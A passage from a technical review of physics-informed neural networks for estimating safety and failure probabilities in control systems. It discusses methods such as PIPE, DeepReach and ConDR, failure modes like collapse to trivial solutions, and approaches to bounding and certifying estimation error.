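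One of the two areas they tested contained what they call rare events. The average chance of returning to the safe set there was 0.985, so the rare event was failing to return, with an average probability of 0.015. An error of 0.003 would be 0.3 per cent of the chance of returning but 20 per cent of the chance of failing to return. A low percentage error in the chance of returning is therefore weak evidence that PIPE estimates the rare event well.

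They also tried PIPE on an inverted pendulum, a pole that a moving cart has to keep within 60 degrees of upright. Its state has four numbers, but the cart's position does not affect the risk under their controller. PIPE's estimates were close to the simulated ones and smoother. But the simulations covered the whole region, so this test shows that the loss works on a more complicated machine but does not test extrapolation. Wang and colleagues write that standard solvers can't handle this equation effectively. That is doubtful, because the equation is within the usual limits of grid methods.

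### Cutting the runs short in reinforcement learning

PIPE learns the risk of a fixed policy from simulated probabilities, while Hoshino and Nakahira's 2024 method learns the safest policy and its safety probability together. It does this by adding the residual and edge losses to deep Q-learning. At every step of a run, the program records the step and updates the network using three random batches of 64 points: one from recorded steps, one of collocation points over the whole horizon, and one of points at the edges. At each collocation point, the program uses the action with the highest value under the current network.

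They tested this on the two-variable system above, which is safe while its second variable stays between −1 and 1. The full horizon was 2.0 time units, and they repeated each experiment eight times. The version with the equation found a safe policy, which ordinary deep Q-learning often failed to do, and it improved with fewer samples, especially early in training. A control version with only the edge loss separated the effect of the equation from that of the known values at the boundary.

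The equation also worked about as well as reward shaping during early training. The shaped reward added a bonus that was largest midway between the two limits of the safe set. Both methods give the network information between failures, but only the equation does so without changing the reward, so the output can still be a probability.

To test short runs, Hoshino and Nakahira cut the recordings to 1.5 and then 1.0 time units but still had the network estimate the safety probability over 2.0. They compared its estimates with simulations from 100 evenly spaced states. As the runs got shorter, the estimates stayed accurate with the equation but became less accurate without it. The system also failed fewer times during training because each run was shorter.

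Here the data loss trained the network only for remaining times up to the length of the runs. The collocation points covered the rest of the horizon, and the equation linked the two ranges. This extends the estimates to longer times, as the calculation for the drifting point did from T = 1 to T = 1.1, but by training the network instead of taking explicit steps.

The starting states spanned the full width of the safe set, and the first variable's starting values covered the whole range that mattered for the comparison. The test therefore shows that the method extends in time, but it includes no unvisited regions and so does not support the paper's broader claim that the method can deduce the risk of unsampled states.

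The experiment also lacks an important comparison. This system's dynamics do not depend on the clock, so the program could have reused each recorded step for every remaining time up to 2.0, as described earlier. Because the short runs already covered the relevant states, this simple change might have extended the estimates without a risk equation. The experiment shows that the equation helps an algorithm that does not reuse its data this way.

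The weight on the equation also needed adjustment. Hoshino and Nakahira used 0.01 for the main experiment, 0.005 for runs of 1.5 and 0.003 for runs of 1.0, because higher values made training unstable. They attribute the instability to relying too much on the actions that the half-trained network preferred. Someone applying the method to a new machine would have to find a suitable weight, possibly without long simulations to check the answer.

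Hoshino, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Drifting Based on Maximal Safety Probability Learning*, applied the same loss to a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The state consisted of 15 numbers, and the equation used an approximate model of the car. In an ordinary corner, the network learned to keep the car within a metre of the lane's centre. Its estimates fell, as expected, at higher speeds and near the edge of the lane, but the probabilities differed between the ten networks they trained. The researchers acknowledge that the accuracy needs further investigation.

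The equation in this study left out the noise term. Without noise, a given state and policy lead to a single future, so the exact solution would be 0 or 1 almost everywhere. Any probabilities in between had to come from the recorded runs, the smoothed edges or imperfect training. The equation also ignored the motion of the road points ahead of the car, which made up 10 of the 15 numbers in the state. The equation may still have helped the network find a safe policy, but it could not provide correct probabilities.

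Hoshino and colleagues show 20 simulated runs through a faster corner, using the network that had driven best in earlier tests. It kept the car on the track in all 20 while the car slid sideways through the bend. At the lowest of the four learning rates, six of the eight networks failed to learn a safe policy. The car study also did not test the method without the equation, so it shows that the combined method can produce a skilful driver but not how much the equation contributed.

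### Training with no runs at all

Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, trained a network without any recorded runs. The network estimates the worst-case margin over a limited horizon. Its equation has no noise term because it models the disturbance as an opponent with limited strength. At each state, either the present margin is the smallest, or the worst-case margin changes with the remaining time as the worst-case motion requires.

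In the earlier example, where wind pushes the drifting point back, a top wind speed of 1.5 would make the point approach the hazard at speed 0.5 in the worst case. If the point starts at distance 4 with ten time units left, the margin is 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −1, so the state is unsafe.

DeepReach learns these values from the end of the horizon backwards. With no time left, the value at every state is the present margin, so the program first trains the network on that alone. It then gradually lengthens the remaining time, drawing new random states at each iteration and penalising the network for failing to satisfy the equation. The network therefore learns correct values near the end of the horizon before it learns the earlier values that depend on them.

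The penalty at the final time stays in the loss throughout. Without it, the network could satisfy the equation by returning the same very low margin at every state, like the earlier critic that outputs −100 everywhere.

The controller and the disturbance both choose their actions from the slope of the value, so the network has to represent slopes accurately. Bansal and Tomlin found that networks made of straight-line pieces represented slopes badly, so they used sine functions instead. They applied the method to a collision problem with several vehicles, which has nine state variables, and to driving through a narrow passage, which has ten. Both problems are too large to solve on a grid.

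DeepReach is the clearest case of using an equation instead of recorded experience, but it does not estimate a probability. Its answer depends entirely on the assumed dynamics and the disturbance limit, and it trains on no observations of the real machine that could expose a mistake in either.

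## Keeping the training from settling on a false solution

A network trained on the risk equation can settle on a badly wrong answer even when the equation is exactly right. One well-known example is a *trivial solution*, a nearly constant function that satisfies the equation almost everywhere but gives the wrong risk. A constant has no slope or curvature, so its residual is zero at every collocation point.

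### How a wrong answer gets a small residual

For the drifting point, the answer "no risk anywhere" satisfies both the equation and the initial condition, and it is nearly correct far from the hazard. It violates only the condition at the hazard, where the risk should be 1.

A penalty at the hazard doesn't necessarily rule out this answer. Suppose a network outputs 1 at the hazard, drops smoothly to 0 within a distance of 0.001, and outputs 0 beyond that. It meets the edge condition exactly. If training uses 1,000 random collocation points at distances between 0 and 10, there is a 90 per cent chance that none falls in the layer where the output drops. In that case the residual is zero at every collocation point, as it would be for a perfect solution. But the network gives a risk of 0 at distance 1, where the true risk over ten time units is 0.135.

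The residual is enormous inside the layer because the curve bends sharply there. If the drop follows a cubic curve, the mean squared residual over the whole region is about 300 million, but its average over 1,000 points is usually zero.

Real networks seldom produce such a thin layer, because they need very large weights to change so fast. They can also fail to meet the edge conditions at all, as Nayak and Gupta (2026) found in *Boundary-Layer-Induced Failure of Standard Physics-Informed Neural Networks*. Their test equation describes a steady flow, but it also gives the chance that a drifting point reaches a target at 0 before a hazard at 1. When the drift towards the target is strong compared with the noise, this chance is almost 1 nearly everywhere and falls to 0 just beside the hazard.

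In the hardest case, the solution falls from 1 to 0 within the last 0.005 of the interval. The network output about 0.5 everywhere, which splits the error evenly between the two edges. Its residual loss was only 0.0026, but its edge loss of 0.5 revealed the failure. A shortage of points does not explain this, because about 50 of the 10,000 uniformly distributed points fell in the narrow strip. The network failed in the same way when the strip was ten times as wide and held about 500 points. The equation was not unusually hard, since a conventional solver using local polynomials kept its largest error below 0.005 on the same problem.

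Some designers build a condition into the network so that it holds without training. *ConDR* (2026) describes a version of DeepReach whose output is the present margin plus the remaining time multiplied by a network, so the output always equals the present margin when no time is left. The equivalent for risk would be the remaining time multiplied by a network, but this would not rule out zero risk everywhere, because the network could simply output 0. Building in the value at the hazard would be more useful, although the risk estimate could still drop to 0 within a thin layer around the hazard. *ConDR* also notes that the usual loss penalises positive and negative residuals equally, which allows the network to classify unsafe states as safe.

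### Six collapses in ten runs

In a 2026 study, Hoshino and Nakahira compared three ways of training on a problem with a known answer. A point moves along a line at any speed up to 1 in either direction, with unit noise. It has to reach x = 2 within two time units and has nothing to avoid. The best policy is to always move right at full speed, which succeeds from x = 0 in about 63 per cent of attempts.

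The chance of success satisfies the same kind of equation as the risk, with the target in place of the hazard. A constant value of 0 is again correct everywhere except at one edge.

The first method was TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a policy network and two critics from runs. The second, physics-informed policy iteration, fits a critic to the equation for the current policy, uses the critic to improve the policy, and repeats. It does not train on the outcomes of runs. The third, the paper's own method, combined the two. Each method was trained ten times, each time from a different random starting point, or seed.

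TD3 learned the task in all ten runs, but its values were less accurate than those of a successful equation-based run. Policy iteration succeeded in four runs and collapsed in the other six, which ended with much lower rewards. The combined method came close to the best possible reward in all ten runs, and its values were about as accurate as those of the four successful policy-iteration runs.

Ten seeds are enough to show that the combined method is more reliable than policy iteration. If the two were equally reliable, all six failures would fall on one of them only about 1 per cent of the time. The combined method may still collapse sometimes, since ten successes in a row are compatible with a collapse rate of up to 26 per cent.

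The six failed runs had equation losses no larger than those of the successful runs, and their edge losses fell to similar levels. Anyone choosing among the ten networks by these losses could easily have picked a failed one. One possible reason is that the correct solution jumps at the edge of the target when time runs out, so even a good network has some loss there.

Hoshino and Nakahira then measured the temporal-difference loss of every network on recorded runs, including networks that had not trained on it. The failed networks had a much larger loss than the others. When a run enters the target, the training target for the preceding step is 1, so a critic that outputs almost 0 there makes a large error.

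This test easily detects a false solution here because success is common. Summed over a run from x = 0, the expected squared temporal-difference error is 0.63 for a critic that always outputs 0 and 0.23 for the correct critic. In the earlier comparison, for the drifting point at distance 3, the event happens once in 400 runs and the two errors are almost equal, so recorded runs are little help in detecting a false solution.

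### Runs first, equation later

The combined method starts by training the critic on runs and then gradually replaces that training with the equation and the edge conditions. After k updates, the weight on the equation and edge losses is

η(k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(k − c)))

and the weight on the temporal-difference loss is 1 − η(k). The number c sets the midpoint of the change and α its steepness. Hoshino and Nakahira used c = 50,000 and α = 0.0001. The equation's weight is therefore 0.007 at the start, 0.12 after 30,000 updates, 0.5 after 50,000 and 0.99 after 100,000.

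Training lasted 200,000 updates, so the runs had almost no weight in the second half. They served to give the critic roughly the right shape, so that the equation could then correct the details. From a random start, the equation often led to a nearly constant function. Most of the remaining error was near the jump at the edge of the target.

Starting with runs also eases the problem, described earlier, that a half-trained critic selects poor actions and training then enforces the equation for those actions. The runs give the policy a direction before training shifts to the equation.

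*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a similar order for worst-case margins. Its network first learns approximate values that a planning method computes at sampled states. It then trains on the equation over gradually longer times, followed by fine-tuning.

### The drifting car

Hoshino and Nakahira's second test was much harder. A simulated car had to reach a controlled drift, in which it slides sideways through a bend at a steady angle, without leaving the road or spinning. The drift is unstable, so small disturbances grow unless the controller corrects them. The state had eight numbers: the car's sideways and heading errors relative to the path, two velocities, the rate of turn, the steering angle, the road friction and the time left. The critic's inputs were this state and the controller's two actions, which were the steering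 rate and the force along the car's length. Unlike the 2024 drifting study, this test included random disturbances.

TD3 could not learn from starting states spread over the whole range, because most runs ended before reaching the drift and so carried little information about how to recover. The researchers began with states close to the drift for a million updates, then widened the range and continued to five million. They added the equation and edge losses only after that. They kept the temporal-difference loss at full weight throughout, instead of phasing it out as in the simpler problem.

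Two mismatches between the runs and the equation made the critic unstable. The first was that every run started with the full horizon remaining, while the equation applied to all remaining times. As the equation's weight rose, the critic collapsed and the policy got worse. Starting the runs with random remaining times gave the two kinds of training more states and times in common.

The other mismatch concerned the collocation points. Spreading them uniformly over the eight-dimensional region imposed the equation strongly in places without runs, which often destabilised training. The researchers therefore took most points near states in the replay buffer until the policy was stable, then gradually added points farther away. This is awkward because the method's attraction is that it needs no runs at its training points. The equation still applies where there are no runs, but in this case the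 network could learn from it there only after runs had established the solution nearby.

OpenAI's Codex, a language-model coding agent, helped find a workable schedule by reading summaries of completed training runs and proposing new weights and ranges for the collocation points. Each proposal was used for another million training updates. Codex's instructions were to match or exceed TD3's rewards and to reduce the gap between the critic's values and simulated success rates.

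To measure accuracy, Hoshino and Nakahira compared each critic with the simulated success rate of its own policy:

| Training | Mean squared error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, full horizon at the start of each run | 0.0657 | 0.256 |
| TD3, random horizon | 0.0636 | 0.252 |
| Combined, after 10 million updates | 0.0617 | 0.248 |
| Combined, after 15 million updates | 0.0586 | 0.242 |

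The square root in the last column puts the error on the same scale as the probability. The best critic was typically wrong by about 0.24, so a state with a true success rate of 0.9 could easily get an estimate of 0.66. This is far too inaccurate for a safety filter that has to keep the risk below a few per cent. The procedure reduced the typical error by only 0.01 to 0.014.

The average combines opposite results in different regions. TD3 was more accurate near the states its runs had visited, while the combined method did better farther away. After 15 million updates, the combined method had the lowest error in the two most distant groups of states, which is the pattern one would hope for from an equation that extends estimates beyond the data. But all the methods had smaller errors in the farthest group than in the second farthest, because the true success rate in the farthest group is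 often close to zero and therefore easy to predict.

The search favoured schedules that reduced the same kind of error the final comparison reports, so the gain may also be overstated unless the final test states were separate. TD3's own stage ended at five million updates, so some of the improvement may come from longer training.

The critic learned useful features of the problem. In one example, the car's sideways slide and rate of turn looked recoverable, but the car was too far off its path to reach the drift. The critic gave this state a low value, and simulated runs from it failed. A filter that only has to rank states could use such a critic sooner than a tester who needs a probability.

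### Blocked propagation or overfitting?

Researchers disagree about why networks trained on equations settle on false solutions. An early experiment fits both of the main explanations. Leiteritz and Pflüger (2021), in *How to Avoid Trivial Solutions in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict the motion of a weight on a spring, giving it only the starting position and speed. The network reproduced the oscillation with 68 random collocation points, but with 32 it followed the motion for a while, then switched to zero in a gap between two points and stayed there. A weight resting at zero also satisfies the equation, so the residual was large only around the switch.

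One explanation is that the correct solution failed to spread past the gap. In *Mitigating Propagation Failures in Physics-informed Neural Networks using Retain-Resample-Release (R3) Sampling*, Daw, Bu and colleagues (2022) argue that correct values have to propagate inwards from the edges, the only places where the network learns them directly. If points in the interior settle on a trivial solution first, they pull their neighbours towards it. The correct and false regions then meet in a narrow band with a very high residual.

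If this account is right, a few residuals should be far larger than the rest. Daw and colleagues tested this on an equation for a wave that travels without changing shape. At a wave speed of 10, both the loss and the true error fell during training. At a speed of 50, the loss fell but the error did not, and two statistics that measure this imbalance rose sharply.

After each update, their remedy, R3, keeps the collocation points whose residual is above average and replaces the others with new random ones. Points therefore collect in the difficult band until training has reduced the residual there. The table shows relative errors after 300,000 rounds of training with 1,000 points. A network that always output zero would have an error of 100 per cent.

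| Collocation points | Error at speed 30 | Error at speed 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 107.5% | 108.7% |
| Redrawn in every round | 1.35% | 56.9% |
| R3 | 0.78% | 1.98% |

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) trace blocked propagation to the design of the network in *ProPINN*. In a conventional solver, changing the value at one grid point directly affects its neighbours, but a neural network update that corrects the output at one point may barely change the output next to it. They measure this influence by comparing how the outputs at two nearby points depend on the network's weights. To fix the problem, they designed a network that combines information from several positions around each point. On the wave at speed 50, it reduced the relative error from 0.778 to 0.018, while all five designs that process each point separately failed.

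Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, argue instead that failed networks have memorised their training points. They plotted the residual both at and between the collocation points, and found that in failed networks it was low at the points and high between them. As their explanation predicts, the loss fell on the training points but stayed high on new ones.

They also varied the number of points for an equation describing a vibrating string. Earlier work had solved it with high-precision arithmetic and a grid of 10,201 points. With the same precision but only 144 points, the network failed until they added a penalty on how quickly the residual changes from place to place. This penalty makes it harder for the network to keep the residual low only at isolated points. Leiteritz and Pflüger had proposed a similar penalty five years earlier.

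Neither explanation accounts for all the results. Constantly redrawing the points should solve the problem if memorising fixed points is the only cause. Redrawing worked in Daw and colleagues' test at speed 30 but left an error of 57 per cent at speed 50. Hoshino and Nakahira also describe drawing 1,000 new points at every update. If they did the same in their policy-iteration runs, six of the ten runs collapsed even though there was no fixed set to memorise.

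However, Andersen and Matsubara solved the wave at speed 50 with an ordinary network that processes each point separately, with a relative error of about 0.000005, so the design that Ma and colleagues blame is not enough to cause failure. The two accounts may overlap, because a penalty that flattens the residual between points ties neighbouring outputs together, which could help correct values spread.

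In a third kind of failure, a high loss shows that training has not succeeded. Andersen and Matsubara found one equation on which both the training and test losses stayed high, and higher numerical precision fixed the problem. Nayak and Gupta's network, with its large edge loss, is another example.

| Cause | What to look for | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked propagation | A narrow band of very high residuals between correct and false regions | Put more points in the band, train from the edges inwards, or use a network that links nearby points |
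| Overfitting | Low residuals at training points and high ones between them | Use more points, redraw them, or penalise rapid changes in the residual |
| Stalled training | A loss that stays high on both training and new points | Use higher precision, a better optimiser or different loss weights |

In a risk problem, training from the edges inwards helps only if the network has learned the correct value at the hazard. *Curriculum Learning of Physics-Informed Neural Networks based on Spatial Correlation* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the region into layers and gives an inner layer little weight until the residuals in the outer layers are small. With the method's decay setting at 1, the next layer's weight is 0.007 when the outer losses add up to 5, and 0.90 when they fall to 0.1. But a network that outputs the same value everywhere also has small residuals in the outer layers, so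 it would meet this condition at once.

Most of these experiments used equations without a policy, and several had no noise term. They are good evidence of how networks fail, but a less reliable guide to which remedy will work for estimating risk. When a policy is also being learned, a false critic produces bad actions, and neither explanation covers this problem.

### Checks during training

The simplest check is to compute the residual on new random points that training never uses. Andersen and Matsubara used 10,000 of them to test a network trained on 400. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) warns that a small total loss can hide errors at the boundary and spikes in the interior, so the edge losses need separate figures, and the largest residual is worth recording as well as the average. Even 10,000 uniform points would miss the 0.001-wide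 layer in the earlier example 37 per cent of the time.

A lower residual does not always mean a better network. In *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks*, Musah (2026) trained 64 pairs of networks on two physical equations. One network in each pair satisfied a required relation by design, while the other was only penalized for breaking it. In 83 per cent of pairs, the penalized network had the lower residual but violated the relation. Some figures in the paper's text and tables disagree, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact percentage. Musah proposes rejecting networks that break the edge conditions or are nearly constant before comparing residuals, which is sensible for risk estimates too.

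Training from several random seeds shows whether success depends on luck. At the 60 per cent collapse rate that Hoshino and Nakahira found for policy iteration, three runs would all collapse 22 per cent of the time, and five runs 8 per cent. Collapsed networks may agree closely with one another, so the estimates also need to be compared with an outside reference.

Simulated runs can expose a false solution, especially when they start from states where failure should be common. Fifty runs of the drifting point from distance 1 over ten time units would produce about seven failures on average. The chance of seeing none is less than one in a thousand, so the runs would almost certainly refute a solution that predicts no risk anywhere. Fifty runs from distance 3 would usually contain no failures and so would not expose the false solution. A simulator built on the same equations can reveal bad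 training, but not an error in the equations.

Finally, it helps to plot the estimated risk against distance from the edge of the safe set, with most points close to the edge. Placing 1,000 test points within 0.1 of the drifting point's hazard would put about ten of them in the false layer. The correct risk over ten time units is 0.98 at distance 0.01 and about 0.82 at distance 0.1. An estimate that has dropped to zero at either distance is wrong, even if its average residual is small.

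## Bounding the error where no run has been made

Simulated runs can refute a risk estimate at the states they start from. At every other state, the main evidence is that the network nearly satisfies the risk equation. We therefore need to know how large the error can be when the residual is small. Several theorems bound this error, but some of the bounds are far too loose to use.

### The guarantee for PIPE

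Wang and colleagues prove a bound for PIPE, their physics-informed risk estimator, which they call Theorem 5. It has three conditions:

- The average error at the edges (the boundary of the safe set and the end of the horizon) is below δ₁.
- The average size of the residual, over the whole region of states and remaining times, is below δ₂.
- The network, its residual and the true risk are all Lipschitz continuous, so none of them changes faster than some rate ℓ.

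The error at every state and time then satisfies

|F − R| ≤ E₁ + C E₂ / σ²

Here F is the estimate, R is the true risk and σ is the strength of the noise. E₁ and E₂ are upper bounds on the worst edge error and the worst residual. The theorem gives both bounds in terms of the averages δ₁ and δ₂. The constant C depends on the region and the dynamics.

The bound applies to states that no run has visited, where, by Corollary 1, a network trained on data alone can be wrong by any amount. How useful the bound is in practice depends on the size of its numbers, and the proof gives the formulas for them.

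The constant is C = exp(αw) − 1, where w is the width of the region along one state variable. The proof sets α to at least 1 + β, where β is the largest drift divided by half the squared noise strength. PIPE's test has a width of 12, a drift of 1 and unit noise, so β = 2 and α = 3. C is then exp(36) − 1, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, and the last step of the proof doubles it. The argument also works with α = 2.42, but this only lowers C to about 4 × 10¹².

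Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so a bound above 1 is useless. This bound falls below 1 only if the worst residual is at most about 10⁻¹⁶, or 10⁻¹³ with the smaller α. Neural networks usually compute with about seven significant digits, which is far too few to reach either figure.

The constant is so large because the proof does not use the time limit. A residual adds to the error for as long as a run stays in the region. If the drift pushed the system back towards the middle from both sides, a run could stay there for an exponentially long time, and the constant has to allow for that case.

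### From the average residual to the worst

The step from δ₂ to E₂ also loosens the bound considerably. Suppose the residual is zero except for one spike of height h, whose sides can't be steeper than ℓ. The spike is then about h/ℓ wide in each of n + 1 directions, one for each state variable and one for time, so it adds an amount proportional to hⁿ⁺² to the average. The bound on the spike's height is therefore proportional only to the (n + 2)th root of the average.

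PIPE's test has one state variable, so the theorem takes a cube root. If the average residual were one millionth and ℓ were 1, the limit on the worst residual would be 0.107. A cone-shaped spike in a corner of the region could reach 0.077 under the same conditions, so no proof could bring the limit below that. With seven state variables, the theorem takes a ninth root. Halving the limit then requires an average residual 512 times smaller, and dividing it by ten requires one a billion times smaller.

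Given these numbers, a small average residual rules out very little, so it is not surprising that some networks collapsed to a false solution despite their small losses.

The third condition fails in PIPE's own test because the probability jumps at the corner where the boundary of the safe set meets the end of the horizon. A continuous network has only one value there, so its worst edge error is at least 0.5. The true risk isn't Lipschitz continuous either. Close to the hazard, its slope is about 0.8/√T, where T is the time remaining. The slope is about 80 when T is 0.0001 and grows without limit as T falls to zero.

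In an experiment with varying drift speeds, Wang and colleagues found larger errors only at this corner. They argue that these errors don't matter in practice because controllers need the risk over long horizons. That is reasonable advice for using the estimate, but the theorem still applies only to a smoothed version of the problem.

By their Theorem 6, the network converges to the true risk as the number of training points grows without limit. The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, and it doesn't give a rate, so an engineer can't use it to work out how many points are enough.

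### A bound that grows with the horizon

A simpler argument gives a much better result. Suppose the residual is between −ρ and ρ everywhere and the edge error is at most δ. Adding δ + ρT to the estimate, where T is the remaining time, raises it to at least the true risk at the edges. The ρT term also adds ρ to the estimate's growth rate in T without changing its slope or curvature across states, so the raised estimate grows at least as fast as the risk equation requires.

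Now consider the gap between the raised estimate and the true risk. The gap starts at zero or more. To become negative, it would have to sink below zero at some state, where it would have a minimum. The slope at a minimum is zero and the curvature is not negative, so neither drift nor noise can pull the gap down any further. The true risk therefore never exceeds the raised estimate. Subtracting δ + ρT instead gives a lower limit in the same way, so

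|F − R| ≤ δ + ρT

Mathematicians call this argument the *comparison principle*. In PIPE's test, it reduces the factor multiplying the worst residual from about 9 × 10¹⁵ to 10.

The earlier sum of local errors gives the same bound. In continuous time, the sum becomes the average total residual along a run, which is at most ρT, plus the average edge error where runs end.

Even this bound is too loose for small risks. With a worst residual of 0.001 and a horizon of 10, the error could be 0.01, while the drifting point's risk from distance 3 is only 0.0025. Even with a correct estimate, we could conclude only that the risk is at most 0.0125, so we couldn't rule out a risk above 0.01. Knowing this risk to within 10 per cent would take a worst residual of 0.000025 and almost no edge error.

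Gim, Yang and Kim (2026), in *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations*, prove a bound of this form for a harder problem. A controller tries to keep a noisy system out of a target at a fixed time, while an opponent tries to force it in. They use separate upper and lower estimates, so they need to bound each estimate's residual in only one direction.

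They also handle the jump at the target's edge by replacing it with two narrow ramps, one that never exceeds the original function and one that never falls below it. The true probability lies between the results for the two ramps, which differ by at most the chance that a run ends close to the edge. For the drifting point, counting runs that end within 0.01 of the hazard as partly failed would raise the ten-unit risk from distance 3 by less than a billionth. But the network then has to satisfy the equation on a very steep ramp.

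A computer can check only a bounded region, and nobody knows the true risk at that region's artificial outer edge. Gim and colleagues assume the worst there, requiring the upper estimate to be at least 1 and the lower one to be at most 0. The edge therefore has to be far away. If we cut off the drifting point's region at distance 20, the upper limit at distance 3 rises by about 0.017, which is the chance that the point gets that far in ten time units and is seven times the risk itself. With the edge at distance 30, the limit rises by less than one ten-millionth.

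### Proving the worst residual

The horizon bound requires the largest residual anywhere in the region, which sampling can't establish. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a published network that models how a pollutant spreads through groundwater. The largest residual was 0.0011 among 10,000 random points, but 21.09 among a million points.

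A proof has to cover whole boxes of states at once. *Interval arithmetic* does this by replacing each number with a range. For example, x − x² never exceeds 0.25 when x is between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms separately, so it subtracts the smallest possible x² from the largest possible x and gets an upper limit of 1. If we split the range into ten pieces and bound each one, the limit falls to 0.35, and with a hundred pieces it falls to 0.26.

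Splitting works well in one dimension, but dividing seven state variables and time into a hundred pieces each would produce 10¹⁶ boxes. Gim and colleagues used splitting to complete a proof for a game with one state variable. They also trained networks for problems with three, four and ten state variables, but tested these only against reference solutions and simulated runs. They say that a small loss or a sampled maximum is not enough for a certificate.

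∂-CROWN, a method by Eiras and colleagues, gets tighter limits for each box. It encloses every curved function in the network between two straight lines and carries these lines through the layers to get limits on the network's output, its derivatives and then the residual. Eiras and colleagues applied it to four well-known equations from physics. They note that a bound on the residual doesn't, in general, give a bound on the error of the solution. For the risk equation, the comparison principle lets us derive the second bound from the first.

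Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) combine proof with training in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*. Their network estimates a worst-case margin, as DeepReach does, not a probability. They use dReal, a solver that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that none exist. dReal searches for any state where the error at the final time exceeds ε₁, or any state and time where the residual exceeds ε₂. If it proves that neither exists, the learned margin is wrong by at most ε₁ + ε₂T, the same horizon bound as before.

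If dReal finds a violation, training resumes with a tenth of the new points placed near it, and the solver runs again. The solver allows small numerical deviations, so a reported violation may be false, but a proof that there are no violations is reliable.

The paper works through one system in detail, an object with a position and a speed whose controller sets its acceleration. The horizon is one time unit, and the network has a single layer of 16 neurons.

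| Error limit | Solver time in seconds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1,367 | Proved |
| 0.27 | 22 | Violation found |
| 0.27, after more training | 2,735 | Proved |
| 0.243 | 5,537 | Proved |
| 0.2187 | 237 | Violation found |

After the last violation, further training could not bring even the sampled loss below 0.2187, so the lowest certified error bound was 0.243. That is large for this problem, because the function defining the starting set is only −0.5 at its centre. Each 10% reduction in the bound also doubled the time needed for a proof.

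A larger network could probably fit the equation better, but Solanki and colleagues say that dReal limits the network's size because extra layers and neurons complicate the formulas. Their toolbox includes other examples, such as a pursuit game. Still, the published result shows that this kind of proof is far from handling the networks that people train for cars and aircraft, which can have several layers of hundreds of neurons each.

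### Testing a share of the states

If proof is out of reach, one can instead test a large random sample and accept a weaker conclusion. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, do this for the sets of states that DeepReach classifies as safe. They draw N independent states from the set, simulate the learned controller from each one for the full horizon, and count the runs that fail. If k runs fail, at most a share ε of the set is unsafe, with confidence 1 − β, provided that

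Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if the unsafe share were exactly ε. With no failures, it reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ. For example, 13,809 successful runs support the claim that at most 0.1 per cent of the states are unsafe, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶. If five runs fail, supporting the same claim takes about 25,400 runs.

Lin and Bansal reach this formula in two ways. *Scenario optimisation* treats each sampled state as a constraint on the solution, discards the k constraints that fail, and bounds the chance that a new state violates the solution. *Conformal prediction* ranks the sampled states by a score, here the smallest margin in each run. A new state drawn the same way is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so its average chance of being safe is at least (N − k)/(N + 1). Lin and Bansal prove that conformal prediction reduces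 to scenario optimisation.

Allowing a few failures can make the certified set much larger. In a problem with three cars and nine state variables, 56 per cent of the state space could be certified as 99.999 per cent safe. Lowering the requirement to 99.974 per cent raised the certified share to 81 per cent.

They also retrained the network on the outcomes of simulated runs and then tested it at 99.99 per cent. The certified part rose from 78.2 to 80 per cent for the cars and from 33.4 to 36.6 per cent for a landing rocket. For a rocket that also had to avoid no-go zones, no set passed the test before retraining, but a set covering 19 per cent of the state space passed afterwards.

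The method works for any network and any number of state variables, because neither appears in the formula. However, it needs a simulated run from every sampled state, so it loses the main advantage of the risk equation, which can be checked without runs. Any error in the simulator also affects the method's results.

The result also limits only the share of states misclassified under the chosen sampling distribution, not the error in the worst state. If we sample the drifting point's distance from the hazard uniformly between 0 and 10, the strip within 0.01 of the hazard makes up 0.1 per cent of the states. The risk there is at least 0.98, but a classifier that labelled the whole strip safe could still meet the 0.1 per cent limit.

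A controller may also visit the misclassified states far more often than the sampling does. If some states are up to 50 times as common in use as in the sample, 5 per cent of the states visited in use could be misclassified, instead of 0.1 per cent. This ratio of frequency in use to frequency in the sample also defines the concentrability coefficient.

Random dynamics weaken the conclusion further. In Lin and Bansal's problems, the state and controller determine a single future, so one run shows whether the state is safe. With noise, a run from a state with a 10 per cent risk usually succeeds. The same formula then bounds the average risk over the sampled states, and 13,809 successful runs would show that this average is at most 0.1 per cent, but not that the network's probability is right at any particular state.

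### Making the errors fall on the safe side

Many users of a risk estimate can tolerate some false alarms but not missed dangers. The usual training loss doesn't reflect this preference. *ConDR* changes the loss so that the learned worst-case margin tends to be too low instead of too high.

The method builds on DeepReach. Let r be the rate at which the margin changes with the remaining time, minus the rate that the worst-case motion requires. If r is never positive and the learned margin never exceeds the present one, then by the comparison principle it never exceeds the true one either. The network then never classifies an unsafe state as safe.

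ConDR meets the condition on the present margin by design, because its output is the present margin minus a positive quantity that grows with the remaining time. For the other condition, its main loss is the amount by which r exceeds −ε, where ε is a chosen safety margin. Residuals below −ε add nothing to this loss, so using it alone leads to a useless solution in which every state is unsafe. Another term penalises points where r is not close to −ε and the learned margin is not close to the present one. A weak penalty on residuals below −ε helps the optimisation.

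The exact solution of this shifted problem is never above the true margin and at most ετ below it, where τ is the remaining time. In the earlier example, a wind of up to 1.5 pushes the drifting point towards the hazard at a net speed of 0.5. From distance 6 with ten time units left, the true worst-case margin is 1. With ε = 0.02, the shifted solution is 0.8, which is what the worst-case margin would be if the wind could reach 1.52.

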